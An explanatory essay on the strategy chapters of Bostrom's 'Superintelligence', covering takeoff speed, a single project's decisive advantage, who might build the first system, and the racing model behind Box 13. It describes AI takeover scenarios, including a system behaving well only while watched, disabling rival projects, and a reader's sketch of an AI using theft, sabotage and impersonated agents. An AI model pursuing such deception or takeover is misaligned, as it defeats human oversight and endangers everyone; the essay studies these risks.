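# Race, collaboration and common-good arguments in 2014 writing on superintelligence strategy

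## What is the book, and which ideas do its strategy chapters rest on?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014), by Nick Bostrom, examines how machines might come to exceed humans in general intelligence, and what people could do beforehand to survive that. Bostrom was then a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In the preface he thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century, but he did not claim that a breakthrough was near. He also warned there that many of the book's points were probably wrong, though he considered the rival views in the literature substantially worse.

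The book has fifteen chapters. The first three cover the history of artificial intelligence, the routes that might lead to superintelligence, and the forms it might take. Besides AI, the routes include whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it in software) and the enhancement of human brains. Chapter 4 covers the speed of the transition, and chapter 5 covers whether one project could pull so far ahead that it dictates the future. In chapters 6 to 8, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be very powerful, that its goals could be almost anything, and that catastrophe is therefore the default outcome. Chapters 9 to 13 are mostly about how to control such a system or give it good goals. The last two chapters are about policy. Chapter 14, "The strategic picture", covers which technologies to hurry or delay and how rival projects should treat one another, and chapter 15,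 "Crunch time", covers what to do now.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest (p. 22). The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. The definition does not specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious.

A seed AI is an early system able to improve its own design (p. 29). Its first version might write a slightly better version of itself, which, being smarter, would write a still better one. The idea modifies Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for a "child machine", which would have a more or less fixed architecture and learn as a child does. On this basis, Bostrom warns that attempts at general AI might fail almost completely until the last missing component is in place, so success could come as a surprise.

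Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. It starts when a system matches an ordinary adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014, and ends when a system is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined (p. 63). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties and train experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so existing institutions can respond but nobody has time to design new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (p. 64), though the start of chapter 5 extends the range to weeks (p. 78). In a fast takeoff, researchers could leave a promising program running on Friday and return on Monday to a superintelligence.

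How long a takeoff lasts depends on effort and on resistance to effort, which Bostrom puts into one schematic formula (p. 65):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to further improvement. Recalcitrance can vary while the effort stays the same, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are quick to place, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are quick again.

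Recalcitrance might be low near the human level for several reasons. One is hardware overhang. The world may already have far more computing power than the first successful design needs, so its makers could run many copies at once or run it much faster. Another is unread knowledge. A program that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could finish the Library of Congress in a few weeks (p. 71). Bostrom notes that this second reason applies only if the system reaches human level without having already absorbed the material. A machine that had digested the Internet along the way would already have made those gains.

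The crossover is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Bostrom divides optimization power into the parts that come from the system, the project's staff and the rest of the world, and places the crossover where the system's part exceeds the other two combined (p. 75).

Box 4 of the book shows what this does to growth. If recalcitrance is constant and the system applies all its intelligence, *I*, to improving itself, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives exponential growth. If instead recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* while outside effort is a constant *c*, then early on d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence doubles at a steady rate. Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months, roughly the historical figure for hardware and software together. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals *c*, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* +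 *I*)*I*. The time from the crossover to any level *I* is then (1/*c*) ln(2*I*/(*c* + *I*)). The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at 18 months.

No machine does that, and Bostrom presents the case only as an illustration, since physical limits would flatten the curve. By the same formula, the system grows only about eightfold in the first fifteen months, and nearly all the remaining growth comes in the last three. Whether real systems would grow this way depends on how recalcitrance changes near the human level, and he concedes that its shape there is "not yet well characterized" (p. 77).

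A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination (p. 78). The United States may have held one, or come within reach of one, between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had an atomic bomb (p. 87).

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve all major problems of global coordination. It could be a world democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves (p. 83). A United Nations with no vetoes and a monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a step towards one. The American Baruch plan of 1946 proposed a move in that direction, but Stalin rejected it.

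The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. The book opens with a fable about it, in which sparrows look for an owl's egg, hoping for a strong helper, before any of them knows how to tame an owl. Bostrom distinguishes this problem from a sponsor's difficulty in supervising hired developers, for which ordinary management has remedies (pp. 127–129). With a superintelligence, the machine itself needs supervising, and testing is unreliable because a system that can plan can behave well for as long as people are watching it. A working method of control therefore has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

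### Why the first project might settle the outcome

Chapter 5 combines these ideas by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between a leader and the runner-up. Bostrom gives very approximate gaps for six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed: 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launches, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff of hours or days is shorter than any of these gaps, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had begun. If takeoff lasted several decades, longer than all of the gaps, several projects would go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

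Six races between two superpowers are weak evidence about software. Bostrom looks for a closer parallel in public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers knew in the early 1970s and academics published in 1976 and 1978. That gap was also years long, but this is one case, and the first discoverers kept their work secret.

If one project finishes alone, it could prevent others from finishing, and Bostrom thinks a machine would be readier to do so than a human government. People are wary of gambling everything they own, even at good odds, and they fear the losses a war would bring. They also fear that their allies will turn on them, a risk that a single AI doesn't face because it has no factions. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can turn on the remaining twenty-five, so each member has reason to leave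 the rules alone (pp. 88–89).

If the winners have solved the control problem, their wishes shape the future; otherwise, the machine's goals do. Either way, nobody outside gets a second try. So it matters a great deal who builds the first system, how careful they can be while hurrying, and on whose behalf they are working. The proposals in chapter 14 are meant to influence these things in advance.

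The argument depends on the claim about speed, and Bostrom thought a rapid transition to superintelligence more likely than the experts of the time did. In the surveys he reports, respondents put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, and within thirty years at 75% (p. 20). He granted that a transition so large and so fast had no precedent outside myth and religion (p. 65). At the end of chapter 4, he judged a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one but did not rule it out.

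### A six-month lead

One project could win outright even if the takeoff is not fast. On page 82, Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A second project follows the same course six months behind.

| Month | Leading project | Following project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the human baseline | Six months short of it |
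| 6 | Three months from the crossover | Reaches the human baseline |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months from the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months from the crossover |
| 15 | Three months past the finish | Would reach the crossover |
| 18 | Six months past the finish | Would reach strong superintelligence |

Both projects are in takeoff for half of that year, and the contest looks close. Yet at month 12 the leader has finished while its rival still relies mainly on human engineers. The leader stays three months ahead throughout, but its lead in capability grows explosively. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the distance between them grows once the first passes the top and speeds up on the way down. The leader could use its three months to disable the other project and set up a singleton.

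The example's result depends on how the year is divided. The leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover if its head start is longer than the final stretch, which is three months here. Five of the six Cold War gaps would have been long enough. But if the crossover came after three months, with nine months still to go, a follower six months behind would reach its own crossover at month 9, when the leader was still three months from the end. Both would then be in the explosive stage, and the outcome would be much harder to predict. The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom notes elsewhere that a seed AI could be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry it off on a portable memory device (p. 275).

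### How early readers responded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control problem, sponsored an online reading group on the book, which ran on the discussion forum LessWrong from 15 September 2014 into 2015. Each weekly post summarized about half a chapter and added notes and questions, and readers argued in the comments. The last post, *Superintelligence 29*, covered the closing chapter. The readers had chosen to take part, and many already took the subject seriously, so their comments are better evidence of how the arguments held up among interested people than of public opinion.

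In the group's seventh week, its host, Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), asked why investing money produces steady growth while investing intelligence in itself should produce an explosion. One reader answered that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to a premodern society. Grace also pointed out that most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the system. This counts against the six-month example, because a large lead in the first nine months becomes harder to explain.

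Others discussed how large a jump in productivity a project would need to dominate. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete everybody else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. (The team would produce $10 trillion, about a sixth of Bostrom's $60 trillion figure for world product.) A reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought states were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to plunder states. He agreed that a very rapid and surprising jump could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

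Both sides cited historical cases. One reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and many local allies accounted for much of their success. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the American case plausible but added that the country was a large fraction of the world and that a small group could hardly have done the same.

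### Two pictures of the builder

Her remark is relevant to a choice that much of the writing of the period leaves open. In the small-team scenario, a few people with modest resources make the final breakthrough, drawing on decades of published research. They may work in secret or go unnoticed, and the rest of the world learns what they have done too late to bargain with them.

In the other picture, the builder is a large, well-funded project run by a state, a big company or a group of countries. It needs many specialists and expensive equipment, so rivals and intelligence agencies can detect it and governments can regulate or seize it. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, although the Americans hid that from their Soviet allies despite its size.

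Bostrom thought both were possible on the AI route. The difference matters for chapter 14 because people must know that a project exists before they can invite it into a collaboration or hold it to a promise.

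## Who did Bostrom expect to build the first superintelligence?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that the first machine to match humans may come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers (p. 77). In chapter 5, he does not rule out a lone hacker (p. 83). He never chooses between them, and says that which is more plausible depends on the route people take to superintelligence and on how complicated a working design turns out to be.

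Bostrom's main discussion, "How large will the successful project be?" (pp. 83–87), follows from a question at the start of chapter 5. There, "large" refers to how many people's wishes control the design, and he explicitly excludes physical size and budget (pp. 78–79). The later discussion also covers staff and money. A project can be large by one measure and small by another, since a few engineers may work for a whole nation and thousands may work for one owner.

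### What each route requires

Most routes to superintelligence need big organizations. Whole brain emulation takes many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. A small biotechnology firm might invent one or two drugs that sharpen the mind, but reaching superintelligence through biology or brain–computer interfaces would probably take many inventions and tests. Bostrom therefore expects an industrial sector or a well-funded national programme to back any such attempt.

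Bostrom also considers making organizations and networks so efficient that people become superintelligent collectively, which he thinks would involve much of the world economy. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group, did not understand why it would take so much of the economy. One reader answered with a point from the philosopher Toby Ord, that a much smaller human population could not sustain the industry that makes computers. This suggests that some complex things may need a minimum number of people to exist, but it doesn't show how high that minimum is.

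Bostrom finds the AI route harder to judge. Depending on the design, it might take a very large research programme, or a small group might manage it. A large project is more likely to succeed if the system has many parts that engineers must tune to work together and needs people to load it with custom-made knowledge. If a seed AI can be simple, with only a few basic principles to get right, a small team or even one person could build it.

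The history in chapter 1 has examples of both kinds. The expert systems of the 1980s drew conclusions from facts that specialists supplied and programmers typed in by hand, and companies found the larger ones expensive to develop and keep up to date. Chess, by contrast, needed only surprisingly simple programs. Bostrom also compares the AI methods of his day to Ptolemy's astronomy, which grew more complicated for over a thousand years until Copernicus replaced it with something simpler. But he thinks problems that look easy and turn out to be hard are probably more common than the reverse, and he adds that AI researchers have often overestimated their favourite techniques. His account of the field's history therefore makes a simple seed AI seem somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

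That history does not favour one size of project either. The organizers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, often treated as the start of the field, requested funding for ten men for two months and expected a significant advance that summer. In the early 1980s Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project, a well-funded partnership of government and industry, and several other countries increased their spending in response. The Japanese project missed its objectives, as did its counterparts in the United States and Europe.

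Bostrom also thinks a small project is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most of the earlier progress is in the open literature or in open-source software, because a small team builds mostly on work by outsiders. Unlike a large project, it usually lacks the resources to rediscover what others keep secret.

Computing power also affects who can take part. Bostrom estimated that the owners of a program that runs on a PC could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars (p. 72). If the program already needed a supercomputer, expansion would cost far more, which is one of his reasons for thinking that a takeoff might be slow. In 2014 he thought a small project could get a thousand times more computing power relatively easily, by paying for it or by waiting a few years for prices to fall.

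A small project might not stay small, however. If human-level AI came as a surprise, researchers and investors could rush into a previously minor field, and some of them would join competitors (p. 74). Large organizations suffer from bureaucracy, and their employees have their own interests and leak trade secrets. Bostrom expects these problems to limit an AI project for as long as humans run it (p. 79). An AI whose parts all shared its goals would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Being small is therefore most useful early on, when people still do most of the work.

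### The building team and the sponsoring group

Bostrom separates the people who engineer the system from its sponsors, who control whether, how and when anyone builds it (pp. 83–84). His example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them constructed or operated buildings, and a much smaller group of scientists and engineers created the bomb. The US military controlled those experts, the government directed the military, and the government answered to American voters, who then made up about a tenth of the world's adults. By this measure, the sponsoring group was far larger than the team that created the bomb.

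The tenth is surely too high as a measure of control. The project was secret, so voters could not object to it or choose a candidate who would stop it. They could only judge the government afterwards. A few officials and officers made the important decisions, and voters influenced them mostly because they knew they would one day have to answer for those decisions, though that is still more influence than the subjects of a dictatorship would have had.

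The size of the team building the machine affects whether outsiders can find the project, and the size of the group sponsoring it affects whose interests the machine will serve if its makers can control it. A small laboratory working for an elected government might be hard to find even though it answers to millions of people, while a company with thousands of engineers is easy to find but may answer to only a few shareholders.

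Grace added another group, the people who direct the AI once it exists. A company might sell versions of its system to many organizations, which would adapt their copies to their own ends. In a sense the company's AI would then have taken over the world, but its copies would be acting for much of society. She also argued that all the copies of one program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties would control them. Control could therefore be spread much more widely after the system was built than while it was being built.

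Bostrom doubts that the Manhattan Project would be easy to repeat. Many of its scientists said they joined mainly because of the war and the fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb. He notes that governments might struggle to mount such an intensive and secretive effort in peacetime, and that his other example, the Apollo programme, owed much to the Cold War (p. 276).

### The races behind the six-month lead

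The six Cold War gaps used earlier to time a takeoff are also evidence about who takes part in such a race. Bostrom lists ten countries in Box 5 (pp. 80–82), and the table below shows the first three of them to reach each technology.

| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Gap in months | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
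| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

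Bostrom concedes that the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The fusion bomb is the clearest case. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb with fusion reactions in 1953, but did not test one that drew most of its power from fusion until 1955. Bostrom's gap of 36 months matches the later test, and the gap to the earlier test is less than a year. Britain's intercontinental missile is another odd entry, because Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

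Bostrom was looking for technologies that the rival superpowers thought important for military or symbolic reasons, so a private team had almost no chance of appearing on his list, and states ran all six programmes. The third country came between 5 and 42 years after the leader, so each race was in effect a contest between two governments. The six cases help estimate how far apart two determined states are likely to finish, but they can't show whether a state will be the one to build a superintelligence.

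Bostrom thought public-key cryptography was perhaps a closer comparison to AI than the missile programmes, because it needed no new physical infrastructure. It also suggests much better prospects for small groups, since a few academics working in the open matched the government's cryptographers. Large software projects might be closer still, but he found it hard to give typical time lags between competitors, since firms release software in instalments and competing products do different things.

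He places this within a longer history in which the gaps between leaders and followers have shrunk. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Europeans mastered porcelain about eleven centuries after the Chinese. By the twentieth century, followers could learn from spies and published work, and knowing that something was possible encouraged them to try.

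The likely gap also depends on how many serious contenders there are. In an endnote, Bostrom treats finishing times as draws from a normal distribution and finds that the expected lead shrinks very slowly as the number of projects grows (p. 275). If the standard deviation is one year, the expected gap between the first two finishers is about 13.5 months with two projects, 6.5 months with ten, and a little over 4 months with a hundred. He thought there were usually a handful of serious competitors. He remarks that plenty of people design T-shirts on their own, but only a few firms develop the next generation of graphics cards.

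If building a seed AI were as cheap as in the small-team scenario, the field might be more crowded and the winner's lead shorter. But the model assumes that all the projects have similar prospects. Bostrom thought that if there were many approaches, many would probably be dead ends, and teams pursuing those would not shorten the leader's advantage.

### Could governments find the project?

Bostrom argues that a government would probably try to nationalize a project on its territory if it thought the project was close to a takeoff (p. 84). A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest. It might destroy a foreign project it couldn't acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. One member of the reading group suggested Operation Opera, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a model.

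A state can do any of this only if it knows about the project. In 2014 Bostrom saw no sign that intelligence agencies were looking hard for promising AI work, though he admits in an endnote that they might hide such interest. He attributed the apparent neglect to a widespread belief that superintelligence was far off. He expected the major agencies to start watching the people involved if prestigious scientists came to think there was a substantial chance that it was imminent.

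An agency that only wanted to keep track of the leader might need to follow just the several best-resourced projects. To stop all unauthorized work, it would have to watch a great many individuals and small groups who could make some progress. Their number was already growing. Bostrom reports in chapter 1 that some 160,000 people signed up for a free online course in artificial intelligence that Stanford offered in 2011, and 23,000 finished. One reader concluded that governments would find it easier to outrace small teams than to ban them, and worried that this would encourage an arms race.

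Expensive equipment makes a project easier to find. A brain emulation project would need a lot of it, but Bostrom says AI research "requires only a personal computer" (p. 84), and theorists can do part of the work with pen and paper. This is hard to reconcile with the supercomputers he mentions seven pages earlier, unless he means that research is cheap but the finished system may not be. An agency could mostly monitor supercomputers if the finished system needed one, but would have to monitor people if it ran on a PC.

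Bostrom thought it would not be too difficult for an agency to identify most capable researchers with a long interest in general AI. Most of them have published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on Internet forums or earned degrees from leading departments. The agency could find others by mapping whom the known researchers write to.

Projects that begin in secret are harder to find. A project could hide behind an ordinary software company, and investigators would have to read the company's code carefully to learn what it was making. That takes highly skilled people, so an agency could investigate only a few suspects this closely. Reliable lie detection would make the job much easier. The members of a hidden team would not need to meet, because encryption would let them work from different places. Bostrom suggests that they might then be easiest to spy on while typing, and he imagines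 people sealing themselves into special closets to escape tiny cameras (p. 276). A totalitarian state could respond by sending whole groups of scientists to camps.

A front company could best hide a project by hiring people nobody is watching, but the people most likely to succeed have long records in the field. Well-known researchers who joined in secret would have to explain why they had stopped attending conferences, while unknown researchers would need to be unusually good for people with no visible history.

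Bostrom thought even a watchful agency might miss the breakthrough. Brain emulation would probably advance in steady, visible stages, but AI might give no such warning. Officials could also fail to understand what some outsiders saw. Controversy might make the subject taboo, or officials might associate it with hype and charlatans, as happened to AI during its two "winters", when funders lost interest. Industry might lobby against talk of danger, and academics might sideline colleagues who raised it. He could not rule out "a total intelligence failure" (p. 85), which he thought most likely if the breakthrough came early.

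Political leaders might also ignore good advice. The Manhattan Project began because a few physicists persisted. Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt and Truman both still doubted that the bomb would work even when the project had reached its full size.

### Why plan for the less likely case?

The physicists had so much influence partly because governments were paying so little attention. Bostrom draws the general lesson that a small group of activists will probably find it harder to affect an intelligence explosion once states are actively involved (pp. 85–86). He thinks private individuals can do most to reduce the risk of catastrophe if the big players remain oblivious, or if early work by activists changes which of them get involved, when, and with what attitude.

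Bostrom concludes that activists who want the greatest expected impact may wish to do most of their planning for scenarios in which states remain oblivious, even if they think it more probable that big players will end up in control. Some invented numbers illustrate this expected-value argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that states dominate, in which case a group's efforts cut the risk of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a 20% chance that states remain oblivious, in which case the same efforts cut it by 1 point. Planning for the first case gives an expected reduction of 0.08 points and planning for the second gives 0.2, so the second is the better case to plan for.

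If the group had only three times as much influence in the less likely case, it should plan for the more likely one instead. Bostrom does not estimate how likely each case is or how much influence a group would have in it, so his advice depends on a judgment about influence that he does not defend in detail.

The argument also means that Bostrom's recommendations to individuals in chapter 15 do not establish what he thought most likely. A writer who follows the argument will spend many pages on hidden or neglected projects even while believing that a state will probably take over, and Bostrom leaves room for that belief on page 86.

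Grace noticed that this reasoning overlooks activists' ability to change the probability that large players pay attention, which might be worth doing if the high-leverage scenarios are much better or worse than the others. Szilárd, for example, used his influence to bring a government in. A successful book on the subject also makes official neglect less likely, which weakens advice that assumes it.

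### Doubts in the reading group

Several members of the reading group doubted that a small project could win. In a guest note to Grace's post, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies have usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. It usually sells or leases its invention, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. In war, a group may prefer not to strengthen its enemies, but then it looks for allies, and Christiano expected groups to keep joining forces until only a handful of factions remained.

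On this view, anyone who predicts that a small project will dominate must explain what makes AI unusual. Christiano granted that an abrupt enough rise in productivity would let one project dominate, but he considered such a jump unlikely. In a later comment, he suggested that a sudden change in what counts as valuable would be more realistic. If AI research quickly grew from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Even this would require almost everyone else not to foresee the change, and he thought that clear communication could make it much less likely.

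Grace agreed that trade was a key question. She didn't expect projects to deliberate much over whether to sell their inventions or hoard them in the hope of taking over the world, since circumstances would probably make one choice obviously better. She remarked that the lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power, although writing could reasonably have looked like a way to speed up one's own improvement.

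She also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of overall architecture make a huge difference compared with others. For most big systems, he said, architecture matters much less than "getting lots of detail right". If Hanson is right, AI will mostly resemble the complicated designs Bostrom described, whose many parts need tuning, and large projects will have the advantage. However, Hanson's experience had ended about twenty years earlier, and nobody had since built a general AI whose architecture he could have compared with others.

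Another reader described how a small team might fail. A hedge fund secretly develops a self-improving AI that is very good at breaking into computers, reading business documents and trading. Other traders notice its profits almost at once, and investigators discover that the fund is breaking the law. The AI has had no time to learn how to influence politicians or stop people from switching it off. The reader assumed that these skills take a long time to acquire and that the fund must reveal itself by making money. A team with patient funding could avoid revealing itself this way, but its AI might still need a long time to learn the skills.

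Bostrom wrote that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could closely monitor the leader (p. 82). One reader asked why a government with such good access could not just run the leader's code. Much later, another commenter suggested in reply that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was inferior, and that the code might be written for different hardware. Neither obstacle seems likely to delay a determined state for long, so a small team's lead looks fragile once someone has discovered it.

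Not everyone thought size was so important. One reader pointed out that an AI could combine production with theft and sabotage, as the Italian mafia does when it runs legitimate businesses, infiltrates the police and disrupts those it can't control. An AI might set up apparently separate agents and deny responsibility for their actions, or impersonate companies whose identities it had stolen. Christiano's comparison of budgets doesn't capture this kind of advantage, though a project would need a very capable system to use it.

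Most of these objections are about whether a small team would end up in control. A few people could still make the last critical discovery and then lose it to a company or a state.

### The leading projects in 2026

As of 2026, the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies. They train their largest models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Their work is much closer to the supercomputer project on page 77 than to research on a personal computer, and the leaders are easy to track. The companies also sell access to their models, as Christiano would have predicted. None of them has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the comparison shows only who is ahead.

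The leading AI firms have narrower sponsoring groups than the one Bostrom described for the atomic bomb. Executives, directors and investors decide what to build within legal limits, and voters have only indirect influence. Bostrom expected governments to nationalize a project they thought was close to a takeoff. Private ownership of these firms might mean that governments don't yet believe any of them is that close, or that he overestimated how readily a state would seize a successful company.

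## Why would a race make superintelligence more dangerous?

Bostrom says that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another (p. 246). A project with no competitors can therefore be in a race if it doesn't know that it is alone. His example is the atomic bomb. The Allies wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one, and he thinks they would probably have worked more slowly if they had known it wasn't.

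In Bostrom's terms, a race is more severe the more its competitors put speed before safety. The severity depends on how close the race is, how much capability and luck matter, how many competitors there are, whether they are trying different approaches, and how far they share the same aims. It also depends on what the competitors believe about these factors. Bostrom expected at least a mild race to develop superintelligence and thought a severe one possible.

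A race is dangerous mainly because a team in a hurry does less work on the control problem. Racing states might also attack each other. If one nation is visibly pulling ahead and the winner will take everything, the other may attack in desperation rather than accept certain defeat, and the leader may foresee this and strike first. Bostrom doubts that a state could safely bomb only its rival's AI project, since the attack might start a larger war or fail if the rival had taken precautions (p. 249).

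Bostrom thought a race between companies or universities would cause much less direct damage than one between states, but could turn out almost as badly, because most of the expected harm comes from projects taking fewer precautions. Hostile projects are also less likely to share their ideas about control, so the winning team may never learn of a method that another team discovered.

### The model behind Box 13

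Box 13 of the book (pp. 247–248) describes how careful teams might become careless. A team that fears falling behind takes a little more risk, its competitors respond in kind, and this continues until they all run the maximum risk. The box gives two graphs and several lessons, but the equations are in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from Bostrom's institute. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

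In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

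A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model does not cover teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

The number μ measures how much differences in capability matter compared with reductions in safety precautions. A team can gain at most one point of score by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, two teams are on average more than three points apart, so dropping precautions will seldom change which team is ahead. If μ is 0.1, the teams are almost equal, so a slightly less careful team overtakes the rest.

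Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team was behind its best rival by less than ε. Wherever that rival stands, the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

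*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This agrees with the 2013 report's formula for the probability of disaster, 1 − μ/(*en*).

If μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

Both teams would prefer that both be careful. If both chose a safety level of 0.5, each would have a half chance of winning and, if it won, a half chance that its AI worked, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But if one team stayed at 1 while the other dropped to 0.8, the less careful team would win 68% of the time and expect about 0.54. The careful team would then have a reason to cut back too.

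The same numbers apply to Bostrom's case of the imaginary rival. A lone team that believes it faces one equal competitor will choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, although it would have come first even with complete safety.

### What the teams know

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. The same balancing of gain and cost gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

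*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Strong teams take more safety precautions than weak ones because a weak team is unlikely to win unless it skimps on safety. With *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) when μ is less than *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

In the third version, everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must go below *s* − Δ, so its payoff from competing would be slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1, because the runner-up would compete at any higher level. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is less than *e*.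 Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks of disaster.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
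| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

### Four lessons and their exceptions

One of the four lessons Bostrom draws in Box 13 is that races are safer when capability matters more, which holds in every version of the model. If capability makes no difference (μ = 0), no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought μ would depend largely on the technology, but suggested steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

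Teams also take more care when they have a stake in each other's success. Bostrom recommends cross-investment, and the same reasoning favours mergers and joint projects. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three versions of the model, but it doesn't always remove it. If two teams know only their own capabilities and μ = 1, the risk is still about a third when they hardly care who wins. A team that became more careful would lose to weaker rivals that take less care than it used to, so it has little reason to change.

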